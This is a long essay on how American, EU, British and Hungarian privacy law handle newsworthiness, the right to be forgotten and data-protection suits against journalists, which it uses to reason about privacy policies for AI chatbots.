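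In *Shulman v. Group W Productions, Inc.* (1998), the California Supreme Court explained what newsworthiness means. Justice Werdegar's lead opinion, which three of the seven justices signed, described two extreme definitions. The first treats a fact as newsworthy whenever people want to read it, which would leave nothing of the privacy claim, since publishers rarely print what interests nobody. Under the second, a fact is newsworthy only when the public ought to want it, so judges would have to decide matters of taste.

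Werdegar proposed an intermediate test for private people caught up in public events, under which a court asks whether each private fact has a logical relationship to the newsworthy subject. Publishing even a relevant fact may lose protection if the intrusion is greatly out of proportion to the fact's relevance. Judges had reached similar results before. When a newspaper reported that a candidate for student president was transgender, a California court found little if any connection between that fact and the student's fitness for office. An Illinois court held that gang violence was newsworthy but a mother's words over the body of her murdered son were not.

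Ruth lost this part of her case. The broadcast was largely about the nurse, whose job included calming a frightened and confused patient, so Ruth's fear and confusion were relevant to it. Her lawyers argued that viewers could have understood the rescue without these details. Werdegar replied that the details did not have to be necessary, because the producers could choose how to tell the story. European law is stricter with publishers here, as it allows exemptions only where they are necessary.

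A model could apply the logical-relationship test without knowing who its user is, but the user can supply a story that makes the requested information relevant. Someone who wants the mayor's home address, for example, can say that he is investigating whether the mayor really lives in the town. A developer could reduce this problem by requiring that the information be necessary to the story, since readers of this one need to know only whether the mayor lives there. American law uses the looser standard mainly to protect an editor's freedom from the state, and a chatbot user who gets a narrower answer has not lost that freedom.

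### Obtaining a fact and publishing it

Ruth and Wayne had also sued over the recording itself. The California Supreme Court held that a jury could find the microphone and the filming inside the helicopter highly offensive, and sent those claims to trial.

Under section 652B of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Second, Torts, § 652* (1977), a person who pries offensively into someone's private affairs is liable for intrusion even if nobody publishes anything. Examples include watching a bedroom through binoculars, opening private mail and using a forged court order to inspect personal documents. The press has no general privilege to do these things for a story. According to Werdegar, a journalist's motive can make an intrusion less offensive, but rarely enough to excuse breaking into a home or tapping a phone. Asking people questions is rarely an intrusion, even when the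 information is confidential. She thought judges could be less deferential in intrusion cases because liability does not punish what a newspaper prints.

Reporters mostly use chatbots to gather information, so an AI policy applies at the stage where American law defers to them least. Searching a land register is not an intrusion, whoever does it. But an AI agent might guess the answers to a mayor's security questions, or phone his bank and pretend to be him, and the newsworthiness of what it found would excuse neither. A developer could therefore forbid certain methods outright, even if it allowed an exemption for newsworthy facts.

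The press has the most protection when it publishes information it obtained lawfully. In October 1983 a Florida woman, known in court as B.J.F., told the police that a stranger had robbed and raped her at knifepoint. The sheriff's department left a report with her full name in its pressroom. A trainee from a weekly newspaper copied it, and the newspaper printed her name by mistake, against its own policy. A man then phoned her mother and threatened to rape B.J.F. again. She moved and sought police protection. Florida law prohibited the mass media from naming rape victims, and a jury awarded her $100,000.

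In *The Florida Star v. B. J. F.* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award by six votes to three. It held that when a newspaper lawfully obtains true information about a matter of public significance, a state may punish publication only to serve an interest "of the highest order". The majority accepted that protecting rape victims might sometimes meet this standard, but objected to Florida's approach for three reasons. The government had itself released the name. Publishers were automatically liable, even if the victim's identity was already known throughout the community. And the statute did not cover a person who spread the name among the victim's neighbours, although that could hurt the victim just as much.

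The Supreme Court assessed the public significance of the article as a whole. Because a violent crime is plainly significant, the Court did not ask whether readers needed the victim's name. The California test, which examines each fact, would have been harder for the newspaper to pass.

Justice White, in dissent, pointed out that signs in the pressroom said the names of rape victims were not for publication, and that the newspaper's reporter had admitted knowing this. He doubted that the law would still protect many private facts from the press if it did not protect this one, and accused the majority of obliterating the right to sue over their publication. The majority said that its ruling was narrow and that states could still protect some zone of privacy. White has the stronger argument on the facts, since the state had done a good deal to keep the name secret.

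The ruling limits what a state may punish, but it doesn't require anyone to print the name, and the newspaper's own policy forbade printing it. A developer's rules for its models are closer to that policy than to the Florida statute, so a developer can protect victims' names more strictly than a legislature could.

In 1989 the U.S. Supreme Court's majority left open what happens when someone breaks the law to get the information. The Court took up part of that question in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). An unknown person had illegally intercepted a mobile phone call between Gloria Bartnicki, a teachers' union's chief negotiator, and Anthony Kane, its president. The First Amendment Encyclopedia says they were discussing contract negotiations with a school district. A case summary by FIRE, a free-speech organisation, quotes Kane as saying that if the other side would not agree to a 3% rise, they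 would have to go to people's homes "to blow off their front porches". Frederick Vopper, a radio host, received a tape of the call and played parts of it on air.

In Bartnicki v. Vopper, the Supreme Court ruled for Vopper by six votes to three. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the media are not liable for publishing information of public concern that a source obtained unlawfully, as long as they had no part in the interception. Justices Breyer and O'Connor joined the majority but also signed a separate opinion stressing that the facts were unusual because the intercepted call included a threat of violence. The Court might well have ruled differently on a recording of two teachers discussing a colleague's divorce.

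OpenAI's transformation exception similarly lets a model work on material the user already has, although it does not require the material to be of public concern. If the user instead asked an AI agent to break into a phone company's system and fetch the recording, the agent would be taking part in the interception, and *Bartnicki* would not protect the user.

### The verdict against Gawker

In 2012 the website Gawker published less than two minutes of a video of Terry Bollea, the wrestler known as Hulk Hogan, having sex with a friend's wife. Bollea said he had not known about the camera. Gawker argued that the video was newsworthy because Bollea had often talked about his sex life in public and because other outlets had already reported that the recording existed. Bollea replied that he had done so in character as Hulk Hogan.

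In March 2016 a Florida jury awarded Bollea $140 million. Carroll (2017), in *Making News*, treats the verdict as a very public exception to the deference that American courts usually show the press, and notes that a jury reached it rather than a judge. Gawker filed for bankruptcy in June and settled with Bollea in November for $31 million. Peter Thiel, a technology investor whom Gawker had identified as gay in 2007, had paid for the lawsuit.

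Because of the settlement, no appeal court reviewed the verdict, so the case is a weak precedent. Gawker had some reason to expect to win an appeal. In 2014 a Florida appeal court had refused to order the post taken down, partly because it considered the subject a matter of public concern. The case probably still frightened other publishers, because losing at trial was enough to destroy the company.

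The logical-relationship test explains the jury's decision fairly well. Bollea had made his sex life a public subject, so Gawker could probably have reported that the video existed and described it briefly. The footage added little to that report and intruded far more on his privacy. An AI model could likewise summarise the public part of a scandal without supplying the images.

### Who decides what is news

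Critics of the newsworthiness test say it lets the press decide what is exempt. The American Law Institute wrote in its comments on section 652D that publishers and broadcasters have largely defined news themselves, "as a glance at any morning paper will confirm". If printing something is the best evidence that it is news, the fourth condition protects nearly everything a newspaper prints. Carroll, a law professor at Georgetown University, cites the scholars Richards and Solove, who think this approach virtually nullifies the claim against the media.

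She cites an older study, which found that from 1974 to 1984 people who sued over private facts won 2.8% of their cases against media defendants and 12% of those against others. Some of these lawsuits may have been weak, but the difference between the two rates fits the complaint, as do some of the results. New York's highest court, for example, dismissed a claim by a family of eight whose photograph a magazine had used to illustrate an article about caffeine and fertility. The court left the question of newsworthiness to "reasonable editorial judgment".

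Judges reply that they should not act as editors. Reporters work to deadlines and may make understandable mistakes, while courts review stories months or years later with plenty of time. If a jury could award damages whenever it thought a detail unnecessary, cautious newspapers would drop true stories. Werdegar added that vague standards make it easier to punish unpopular speech. These are good reasons to defer to a considered editorial decision, but they are weaker when nobody made one, as in the *Florida Star* case, where the newspaper printed the name by accident.

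Carroll argues that courts defer to the press because they picture editors questioning each story before it runs. But by 2017 many Americans found their news through social media feeds, which engineers had designed to predict what each user would want to read. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, reportedly said that a squirrel dying in someone's front yard might be more relevant to them than people dying in Africa. Editors who needed clicks had begun to choose stories by what users would want to read.

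Carroll proposes that a media company should have to prove that it assessed newsworthiness before publishing, and that the private fact had some value for free speech, such as exposing misconduct. If it could not, a judge or jury would decide whether the fact was newsworthy on full evidence, with journalists as expert witnesses. The first requirement resembles the British one, and newspapers would probably object to the paperwork again. Her argument is also less convincing for articles that an editor approved and an algorithm only promoted than for material that no editor saw.

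In *Facebook v. Sullivan* (2019), Thomas Kadri and Kate Klonick compared Facebook's moderation with American case law. They found that the company had borrowed the courts' ideas of public figures and newsworthiness, and warned against identifying public figures by algorithm and against deciding newsworthiness ad hoc. AI models raise Carroll's question more sharply, because they write the text as well as choosing the facts. The Swedish ruling on Vivalto's AI-generated articles gave an answer close to hers. A developer that wanted the deference due to an editor would at least have to make its model assess each private fact before disclosing it, and keep evidence of each assessment.

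### Facts that are already public

Newer state privacy laws, which give people rights over data that companies hold about them, avoid some of these disputes by excluding public information. Reynolds explains in *The 'paradox' of publicly available data* that Oregon's law does not count data as personal if it is lawfully available from government records or "widely distributed media", or if a company reasonably believes the person lawfully made it public. California's Delete Act, which expands people's right to have data brokers erase their information, has a similar exclusion, but the GDPR does not.

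The exclusion lets the reporter collect the mayor's land records without claiming a journalistic purpose. It helps a data broker just as much, and neither has to show a public interest in the facts.

Reynolds, an American lawyer, objects that the exclusion covers much that people think of as private, including home addresses and criminal histories. It also undermines laws that let people clear old convictions. A court may seal or erase its record of a minor offence, but a broker that copied the record beforehand can keep selling it. Defenders might say that convictions should have lasting consequences, or that businesses need public data for security. Reynolds considers these arguments outdated and cites research against permanent stigma for former offenders. He suggests making the exclusion temporary, so that a person's rights return once the official record closes.

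An AI developer that copied the exclusion unchanged would let its model give out the mayor's address because the address appears in a property register. Reynolds's version would not prevent that while the register stays open, but it would help someone with an old conviction. A model with web search could check whether a court still lists the conviction before repeating it. If the model's information about the conviction comes from training and it does not search, it may be unable to detect that the record has closed.

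## Google and the right to be forgotten

Reynolds's proposal would give Americans back some control over a public fact once the official record closes. Europeans have had a remedy for old public facts since 2014, when the EU's Court of Justice held that people can ask a search engine to stop listing certain pages in results for their name. The search engine must agree unless the public has a strong enough interest in finding the page by searching for that name. Google, a private company that does not do journalism, therefore applies a public-interest test to hundreds of thousands of pages a year.

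### An auction notice from 1998

In early 1998 the Catalan newspaper La Vanguardia printed two notices of a property auction connected with Mario Costeja González's social security debts. Spain's labour ministry had ordered their publication to attract bidders. Twelve years later a Google search for his name still led to both pages, although he had resolved the matter long before. He asked Spain's data protection agency to make the newspaper change the pages and to make Google stop linking to them. The agency refused to act against the newspaper, because the paper had a legal justification for printing the notices, but granted his request against Google. Google challenged the decision, and a Spanish court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

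In *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union treated a search by name as a separate intrusion from the original article. A reader of La Vanguardia in 1998 learned one fact about a stranger, whereas someone who types his name into Google gets a structured overview of his life, drawn from pages that would otherwise have been very difficult to connect. The court thought this could harm him more than the newspaper page did.

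Google argued that people should take such complaints to the publisher, who knows whether the page is lawful and can remove it. The court replied that other sites can easily copy a page and that some publishers are not subject to EU law. It added that a publisher may be able to rely on the journalism exemption but a search engine apparently cannot, so a person can have a right against Google even without one against the newspaper.

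The right covers results that are inaccurate, inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, including those that have become so over time. The person requesting removal does not have to show that the link causes harm. If the request succeeds, the page stays online and Google can still show it for other searches. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* give the example of an article about John Smith's trip to Paris, which would disappear from the results for "john smith" but not from those for "trip to paris".

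The court held that a person's rights generally override both Google's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the page by name. The public's interest prevails only for particular reasons, such as the person's role in public life. The judges saw no such reason in Costeja González's case, given that the notices were sensitive and 16 years old, but they left the final decision to the Spanish court.

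This presumption in favour of privacy differs from the approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which treats privacy and expression as equal. One justification for the presumption is that the public loses only one way of finding the page. That loss matters little to a historian of property auctions, but it matters more to a voter who has only a candidate's name and doesn't know what to look for.

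A chatbot that answers a question about a named person goes further than Google did, because it reads the pages and writes the overview itself. Its developer could adopt the distinction between searching for a topic and searching for a person's name. The model could then discuss the 1998 notices when asked about the history of forced property sales in Catalonia, but leave out a debt that a private citizen settled decades ago when asked who he is. If he is now running for mayor, his public role would be a reason to include the debt.

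### Sensitive data, convictions and disputed facts

The EU's stricter rules for sensitive data, read literally, would stop a search engine from listing most pages that mention someone's religion or criminal conviction. The Court of Justice addressed this problem in 2019 in GC and Others, a case about four people in France. The pages they wanted Google to delist included a satirical photomontage of a politician, an article that named a man as a spokesman for the Church of Scientology, and reports of a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children.

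The court held that the stricter rules apply to search engines, but only after someone asks for the removal of a link. Google must then normally remove the link, unless the person has plainly made the information public or the link is strictly necessary for other people's freedom of information. For old criminal proceedings, Google should consider how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how long ago it was and the person's role in public life. Even if Google keeps the links, it must arrange the results to reflect the current legal position, so a report of an acquittal should appear above a report of the charge.

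A model can do this more easily than a search engine, since it can put the charge and the acquittal in the same sentence.

The next major ruling, TU and RE v Google, was about a request to delist pages that the people making the request said were false. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* (2022), two managers of a group of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles criticising the group's investment model. They also objected to thumbnail photographs of themselves in the results. The Star's *Google must remove 'manifestly inaccurate' data, EU top court says* (2022) reports that Google refused because it did not know whether the articles were accurate.

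The judges put the burden of proof on the person who complains. The managers had to show that the information was manifestly inaccurate, but they did not need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first. Google could demand only evidence that they could reasonably be expected to find. Panopticon's *Erasure requests* (2022) describes this as an attempt to avoid overburdening either side. Google does not have to investigate the facts itself. If the evidence is unclear, it may keep the link until a court decides, but once it learns of a pending lawsuit over the article, it must warn users about the lawsuit.

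This division of work would also be reasonable for a chatbot, but only if the person it describes knows about the answer and can send evidence. In most conversations the model will have only the article and perhaps a denial published elsewhere. It can report both, whereas a bare link leads only to the article.

### Two businessmen and opposite results

The first English trials on the right to be forgotten concerned two men whose convictions were "spent". Under British law a conviction becomes spent after a set period without serious reoffending, and the law then treats the person for most purposes as if they had never been convicted. The High Court decided both claims in *NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (Warby, 2018) and kept the men anonymous so that the case would not publicise the convictions they wanted people to forget.

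NT1 had been involved in a controversial property business in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A court convicted him of conspiracy in the late 1990s and sentenced him to four years in prison. Until Parliament changed the law in 2014, such a long sentence could never become spent. In June 2014 he asked Google to remove six links, and it removed one. NT2's business had faced public opposition over its environmental practices. He pleaded guilty to two counts of conspiracy in the early 2000s and spent about six weeks in custody. In 2015 he asked Google to remove eight links. Google refused nine days later, saying that they concerned his professional life and were of substantial public interest.

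Mr Justice Warby ruled against NT1 and for NT2. Neither side had argued that a spent conviction settles the matter, so he treated it as one factor and looked at what each man had done since. NT1's offence involved dishonesty. He had never accepted his guilt, had misled the public and the court, and was still in business, so the old reports could help protect people who dealt with him. NT2 had admitted his guilt and shown genuine remorse, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary. His offence did not involve dishonesty, he now worked in a quite different field, and there was no evidence that he might reoffend. One national newspaper report about him was also inaccurate, according to One Brick Court's *PRIVACY* (2018). NT2 received no damages because Google had taken reasonable care.

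Warby's reasons are convincing, but they depended on evidence that a web form can't capture. He heard both men cross-examined and read extensive documents. Each side's barrister called his own client's case "overwhelming", but Warby found the matter more finely balanced. A Google employee with a list of links and a short explanation could hardly have assessed whether NT2 was sorry. A model that comes across an old conviction has even less evidence, though it can often check whether the person still works in the same business.

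Google also tried to rely on the British journalism exemption, which requires a reasonable belief that publication is in the public interest. Panopticon's *A Judgment to Remember* (2018) explains that this failed because Google did not use the data solely for journalism, and because it could not have held that belief when it had never considered the issue.

The first reason is weaker under the 2018 Act, whose exemption can cover a publisher that also uses data for another purpose, such as campaigning. The second reason would still prevent an AI developer from relying on the exemption if it considered the exemption only after a complaint.

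### How Google decides

A person who wants Google to delist a page fills in a web form with the page's address, the name search that leads to it and an explanation of why Google should remove it. Google then checks four things:

1. Is the request complete?
2. Does the person have a connection to a European country?
3. Does the page appear in a search for the person's name, and does it contain the name?
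4. Is the information inadequate, irrelevant or excessive, and does the public have an interest in finding it by searching for that name?

Software sorts the requests and handles straightforward ones, such as those with errors. Trained reviewers, some of whom work for outside contractors, decide the others and can refer difficult cases to senior staff and lawyers. The use of software seems fairly new. In 2019, Google employees wrote that the decisions involved no automation, and the company's British *Right to be forgotten overview* still says that reviewers assess requests manually.

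Google's *Right to be Forgotten Overview* lists the factors that are relevant to the fourth question. The closer the information is to a person's public role, the less likely Google is to remove it. Criticism of an architect's buildings would probably stay, while details of her home life might go. Delisting anything about a head of government would be "extremely rare". Google also considers how old the information is, how sensitive it is, and whether people searching for the name need it, as a patient might need reviews of a surgeon. For convictions, it asks whether the link is strictly necessary, the standard from the 2019 ruling.

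Google also gives weight to other people's decisions about what the public should know. It defers strongly to a government's decision to keep a record online, and considers journalists' judgement, especially for recent articles. It admits it is badly placed to decide whether a claim is true, since it cannot call witnesses or take sworn evidence.

As with OpenAI's allowance for public figures, none of these factors depends on who is asking, so searchers gain nothing by lying about who they are. Google can check a newspaper's website to see whether an article is journalism, which is much easier than finding out whether a user is a journalist. An AI developer could similarly let its model repeat a private fact more readily if a newspaper with editors had published it. That would help a reporter building on earlier coverage, but not one with a new story.

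If Google refuses a delisting request, the person who made it can complain to a data protection regulator or go to court. In 2015 ITPro's *Google refuses to touch 59% of "right to be forgotten" links* reported that the British regulator had handled more than 183 complaints and was investigating 48 refusals. Google tries to tell website owners when it delists one of their pages, without saying who asked, and they can ask Google to reconsider, but Google does not describe any outside appeal for them.

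### What the figures show

The most detailed figures come from Google's own staff. *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten* (Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues, 2019) covers every European request between May 2014 and May 2019. About 503,000 people and organisations asked Google to delist 3.2 million pages, and it delisted 44.5% of them. Many of the others were filed incorrectly, for example with incomplete addresses. Google delisted more than half of the properly filed pages from 2016 onwards.

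Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026) cites Google's transparency report, which shows that Polish requests rose from about 13,800 in 2024 to nearly 24,200 in 2025. Google approves about half of these requests. More than 90% still come from private individuals, although companies, public institutions and politicians increasingly use the procedure.

The overall rate conceals very large differences between kinds of information, as Bertram and colleagues found for the period from January 2016.

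| What the page contained | Pages requested | Share delisted |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information, such as a home address | 106,996 | 96.8% |
| Sensitive information, such as health or sexual orientation | 34,530 | 92.6% |
| Crime | 119,318 | 48.2% |
| Something the person wrote | 127,130 | 34.4% |
| Professional information | 331,693 | 20.7% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 115,438 | 19.5% |
| Political activity or criticism of it | 48,784 | 3.4% |

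The share of requested pages that Google delisted also varied with who asked: 77.2% for minors, 46.5% for private individuals and 13.2% for politicians and officials.

Google's reviewers almost always removed home addresses and almost never removed political criticism, so a rule based on the kind of information would have given the same answer in most of those cases. It would have helped little with crime, where they removed about half the pages. An AI developer could write fixed rules for addresses and political conduct, and keep case-by-case judgement for subjects like old convictions. However, the removal rates don't show that Google was right, and most of the pages with addresses came from directories, where there was little public interest to weigh against privacy.

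There is much less evidence on errors. Bertram and colleagues counted Google's decisions but did not test whether a second reviewer or a judge would have agreed with them. The two British cases, in which Google was right once and wrong once, are too few to give an error rate. In *The Right to be Forgotten in the Media*, Xue, Magno and colleagues (2016) studied 283 pages that news organisations had disclosed as delisted. Of these, 221 concerned sexual assault, murder, terrorism or other crimes. This does not show that Google often erred, because news organisations chose which pages to disclose, and the person who requested a delisting may have been a victim or a witness.

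Some people gave the reviewers false information. A businessman convicted of benefit fraud sent documents that appeared to show a court had later acquitted him, and Google delisted 150 pages. He then asked it to delist reports of another conviction, for forging court documents about his acquittal. The reviewers re-examined the documents he had first sent, found that they were forgeries and restored all the links. A man with two convictions for domestic violence told Google that the first was spent and that every page was about it. The reviewers noticed that some of the pages were about the second.

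The forger fooled trained staff who had days to examine his documents. Google could restore the links when it discovered the lie, but an AI developer cannot take back an address once its model has given it out.

Frequent requesters also did better than others. The thousand busiest, many of them law firms and reputation management agencies, accounted for 16.3% of the pages requested but 23.4% of those delisted. Their success rate was therefore about 64%. They may have chosen stronger cases, or they may have learned how to present them. People could likewise learn how to present requests to fit a published AI exemption.

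### Whether a company should judge the public interest

Critics object that a company decides in private which lawful, truthful pages the public may find under someone's name. The person who wants a page delisted makes their case to Google, but nobody represents the people who might search for it, and the publisher usually learns of the decision only afterwards. In 2015, 80 academics signed an open letter calling on Google to release more data about what it delists and for whom. The 2019 study provided some of this data, but Google still would not disclose the details of its decision process or exactly which pages it delisted.

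Google's incentives are also mixed. It benefits from a complete index, but a person whose request it refuses can complain to a regulator that can fine it. A reader who cannot find a page will rarely know that anything is missing, so Google could be pushed towards removing too much. Its high refusal rate for requests involving politicians and professional wrongdoing suggests it has resisted this pressure, at least in the categories that matter most to the press.

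The usual defence of leaving these decisions to Google is that nobody else could make so many. Between January 2015 and May 2019, Google received requests about roughly 47,000 pages a month. After January 2017 it took a median of six days to process each one, down from 85 days in the first two months. NT1's case took nearly four years from his first request to the judgment, which runs to 230 paragraphs. If every request had to begin in court, most people would give up, and only those who could afford a lawyer would have the right in practice.

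This is a good argument for letting Google decide first, but it does not justify so much secrecy. A better reason for the secrecy is that publishing the delisted links would expose the people delisting is supposed to protect. Google could still reduce the secrecy by letting independent researchers examine a confidential sample of its decisions and report how often they disagree. An AI developer that adopted a public-interest exemption could do the same.

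Google publishes short anonymised examples, and some are more instructive than those in OpenAI's privacy rule. It delisted an interview that a child had given after surviving a terrorist attack, even though the child had agreed to speak. It kept in its search results an article about a senior company figure who had received a long prison sentence for attempted fraud. It also kept a Wikipedia page about a prominent former politician's conviction, although he said the conviction was spent. Each request had some merit, so a model could learn from these examples how to weigh competing reasons.

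### Where the comparison with a chatbot fails

Under the right to be forgotten, Google considers removing a search result only after the person named has found the page and complained. Until then it lists almost everything. A chatbot that worked this way would give a mayor's home address to anyone who asked until he objected, and he would probably not think to object until someone had come to his home.

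The two companies also hear from opposite sides. Google receives the mayor's reasons for removing a page from search results, but not the reporter's reasons for wanting to find it. An AI model receives the reporter's reasons, and the mayor has no chance to reply. If the developer turned Google's presumption in favour of the person who complains into a presumption in favour of the user, it would therefore favour the reporter instead of the mayor.

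A request form could still be useful for facts that are merely old. A man with a spent conviction could ask the developer to keep it out of the model's answers about him, and the developer could apply its decision to every conversation. He would have difficulty finding out what other users see, though. Costeja González could search for his own name and see much the same links as everyone else, but a chatbot's answer depends on how the user words the question and what came before it. The man might ask about himself and get a harmless summary, while an employer who asks whether he has ever been in trouble learns about the conviction.

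## Privacy law used against reporters in Hungary and Romania

People can use data protection law against a publisher to stop a story before it appears or to find out who leaked the documents behind it, whereas persuading Google to delist a page only makes the page harder to find. Article 85 requires governments to guard against this by exempting journalism where necessary, but Hungary has not written a specific exemption. A wealthy family and a business magazine there have been in dispute since 2019.

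### The magazine and the energy drink company

Forbes Hungary, published by Mediarey Hungary Services, prints yearly lists of the country's richest people and largest family businesses. In August 2019 it told the family behind Hell Energy, an energy drink maker, that they would be on its next list. They objected, but Forbes went ahead. According to NAIH (2020), Hungary's data protection authority, the September issue gave the family's surname, the company's name, registered office and estimated value, and the number of generations involved. It printed no photographs or full names. The January 2020 issue named one member of the family among the 50 richest Hungarians, with his age and an estimate of his wealth. Forbes had worked out the figures from public company records.

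In December 2019 the family complained to NAIH and asked a Budapest court for an injunction. *GDPR weaponized*, by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (HCLU), which represented the magazine, recounts that on 19 December the court barred Forbes from publishing any personal data about the family, months before the family filed a lawsuit. Forbes recalled the January issue and took the names off its website. IPI, a press freedom network, pointed out that the owners did not dispute that the information was true. KSL's *Forbes Hungary recalls latest issue due to privacy case* quotes editor-in-chief Márton Galambos warning that this reading of the law would make business journalism impossible in Hungary.

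In July 2020 NAIH fined Forbes's publisher 2 million forints, then about €5,700, because Forbes had not properly weighed its own interests against the family's or told the family the result and their rights. NAIH refused to order Forbes to erase the data or to ban it from using the data again. A second family had also complained about the lists, and EFDPO's *Hungarian DPA Fines Forbes* puts the combined fines in the two cases at 4.5 million forints.

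The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, upheld a decision of this kind in March 2022, according to FRA's *Hungary / Supreme Court / Kfv.III.37.978/2021/10*, a summary that omits the parties' names. The publisher had argued that it was performing a task in the public interest. The judges disagreed, even though the lists included information about public money. They held that the publisher should have relied on its legitimate interests and weighed them against those of the people listed. It had several months to do so. But the judges also found that the lists did not intrude too far on anyone's privacy, because the lists covered only business activities.

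### What happens without an exemption

Simon's *Data Protection, SLAPPs, and Economic Journalism* reports that the Hungarian courts said national law contained no specific journalism exemption under Article 85 of the GDPR. *„Rich Lists” and Data Protection*, a Hungarian journal study, notes that the courts and the data protection authority (NAIH) had only the GDPR to guide them. A publisher therefore has to justify its use of each person's data through a full balancing of interests, and NAIH expected Forbes to tell the people concerned about that balancing beforehand.

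Media Defence's *Hungary*, an article by an organisation that funds HCLU's work, warns that a businessman who gets such early notice of an investigation can hide evidence, put pressure on sources or ask for an injunction. The Forbes lists are a poor example of this danger, since the magazine wrote to the family anyway and had no secret inquiry to protect. The Kúria's view that Forbes had time to weigh everyone's interests is reasonable for an annual list. But having to send the result of that weighing to a suspect would ruin a reporter's investigation into bribery. The British exemption deals with both situations, because a publisher can set aside the duty to inform only if it reasonably believes that complying would hinder its journalism.

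The injunction did more damage than the fine. When deciding whether to grant one, the Hungarian courts compared the harm each side would suffer. HCLU says they counted the magazine's lost sales and the cost of reprinting, but not the public's interest in the story or the fact that news loses value with time. In August 2020 the Kúria held that it could not weigh press freedom at this stage because that would prejudge the later lawsuit. Caution has some merit, since nobody can withdraw a name once thousands of people have read it. But if judges ignore the main reason for publishing, the applicant will nearly always win. HCLU says every such request in its cases had ended in at least a partial injunction.

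Another injunction stopped the political weekly Magyar Narancs from printing a planned article about the same family. The weekly instead published a long account of how the company had suppressed its work, as IPI's *In Hungary GDPR is the new weapon against independent media* describes. People typically learn that they are in a story when reporters send them questions, so reporters who follow professional ethics and ask for a reply are the most likely to face an injunction.

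An AI developer that lets people object to answers about themselves could recreate this problem. If an industrialist complains that a chatbot mentions his state subsidies, and the developer removes them from every answer while it considers the complaint, he gets the effect of an injunction without going to court. It would be safer to suppress home addresses at once but keep information about business or public office until someone has reviewed the complaint.

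### The family's side

The family told NAIH that they kept their business and private lives strictly apart. They said that people with criminal records had been seen around the family estate after the September 2019 list appeared, and that the police had confirmed this. They believed the list had drawn criminals' attention to them. They also objected that the word "family" included children who had nothing to do with running the company.

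The owners made a broader argument in the civil lawsuit that followed the injunction, and that lawsuit reached Hungary's Constitutional Court. The court's decision (Alkotmánybíróság, 2026) omits all names, but its dates and facts match the Forbes dispute. The owners argued that a state subsidy to a company does not turn its owner's relatives into public figures. They said they had never commented on public affairs, backed a party or spoken to the media. In their view, the magazine was selling gossip and presenting it as public debate, and at most the company's finances were a public matter. They also said the courts had accepted the magazine's method of estimating wealth without examining it.

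NAIH had partly shared this view. According to HCLU, NAIH thought the lists satisfied an appetite for gossip and did not perform the press's role as a watchdog. The Kúria agreed that the owners were not public figures by profession, but called them "exceptional" public figures because of their place in the economy, their wealth and their dealings with public money. It held the publication lawful, although Forbes had failed to give the owners information they were entitled to. On 31 March 2026 the Constitutional Court declined to take up the owners' complaint.

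The Kúria's distinction is sound, but the fear of criminals deserves more weight than it received. A published estimate of someone's wealth can attract burglars even without an address. This risk is a reason to leave out relatives and anything about where the owners live, but a weaker reason to conceal who owns a large company that receives public money. A model asked about the company could likewise name its owners and subsidies but not the owners' children or estate.

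### The case in Strasbourg

Forbes largely won the civil lawsuit, but the Kúria's final judgment came only in 2025, more than five years after the injunction. Forbes's lawyers count over 30 proceedings in ten cases with the owners. The owners also sued HCLU for 10 million forints for calling their tactics abusive, and lost in every court.

The publisher took the injunction to the European Court of Human Rights as *Mediarey Hungary Services v. Hungary* (no. 22950/23). The court notified the Hungarian government of the case in February 2026 and appears not to have ruled by early December. The magazine has a good argument, because the court mainly checks whether national judges properly weighed privacy against expression, and the Kúria said when it upheld the injunction that it could not weigh press freedom at all. Hungary could reply that its courts weighed press freedom later, in the main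 lawsuit, and that the magazine won. The list itself should be easier to defend than the Finnish tax lists, since Forbes chose 50 people for their wealth, while the Finnish lists printed the incomes of a million people.

Seven civil liberties groups, led by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, have intervened. Their submission is advocacy and does not discuss the facts of the dispute. They want the court to protect reporting on wealth as strongly as reporting on politics, and to recognise that data protection claims can be abusive. They also propose a cap on fines for public-interest journalism and a quick appeal to judges who know media law.

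Hungarian courts have begun to change their approach without waiting for the European Court of Human Rights. In the Magyar Narancs case, the Budapest Court of Appeal held that the GDPR had not removed Hungary's older protections for the press. It read Parliament's silence about journalism as confidence in the existing balance between data protection and press freedom. HCLU's lawyers call this their best result in six years. The ruling helps reporters only if other courts follow it, whereas a statutory exemption would bind every court.

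### The demand for sources in Romania

Hungary's injunctions stopped articles, whereas Romania's data protection authority tried to find out who had given documents to reporters. In 2018 it ordered RISE Project, a group of investigative journalists, to reveal its sources for files implicating a politician and to explain how it had obtained and stored them. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe reports that the authority threatened daily fines and a penalty of up to €20 million, but not whether it imposed either.

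A regulator can fairly ask a company that bought a list of hospital patients where the data came from, but asking a reporter the same question can end a source's career. An exemption therefore has to limit what the regulator may demand as well as the duties of the press. Article 85 of the GDPR allows this, because the chapter on regulators is among those from which states can exempt journalism.

For a reporter who uses a chatbot, the developer's records are also a danger. Her explanation of why she needs a document can later help to prove that she was working on a story, as the British cases suggest. But if she uploads leaked files and describes the planning clerk who sent them, the same conversation could identify the clerk, and an authority might demand it from the developer without her knowledge. A model applying an exemption should therefore never ask for a source's name, and should require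 no more detail about a story than it needs to judge the request.

### Why a data protection claim can be better than a libel claim

Lawyers call an abusive lawsuit of this sort a SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation". Its purpose is to exhaust a critic with costs and delay, whether or not the claim succeeds. Libel used to be the usual choice. Data protection has several advantages for a rich complainant:

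- **Truth does not end the case.** A publisher that proves its story true will normally defeat a libel claim. A true and politely worded sentence about someone can still breach data protection law.
- **The publisher can lose on procedure.** Forbes could lawfully publish its lists, but NAIH fined it over what it had told the family.
- **The claim can start earlier.** Merely collecting notes counts as processing, so a complainant can act while the reporter is still at work.
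- **There are two places to complain.** In Hungary a person can go to the regulator and the civil courts at the same time over the same article, and the publisher has to answer both.
- **The threatened fines are large.** The maximum is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

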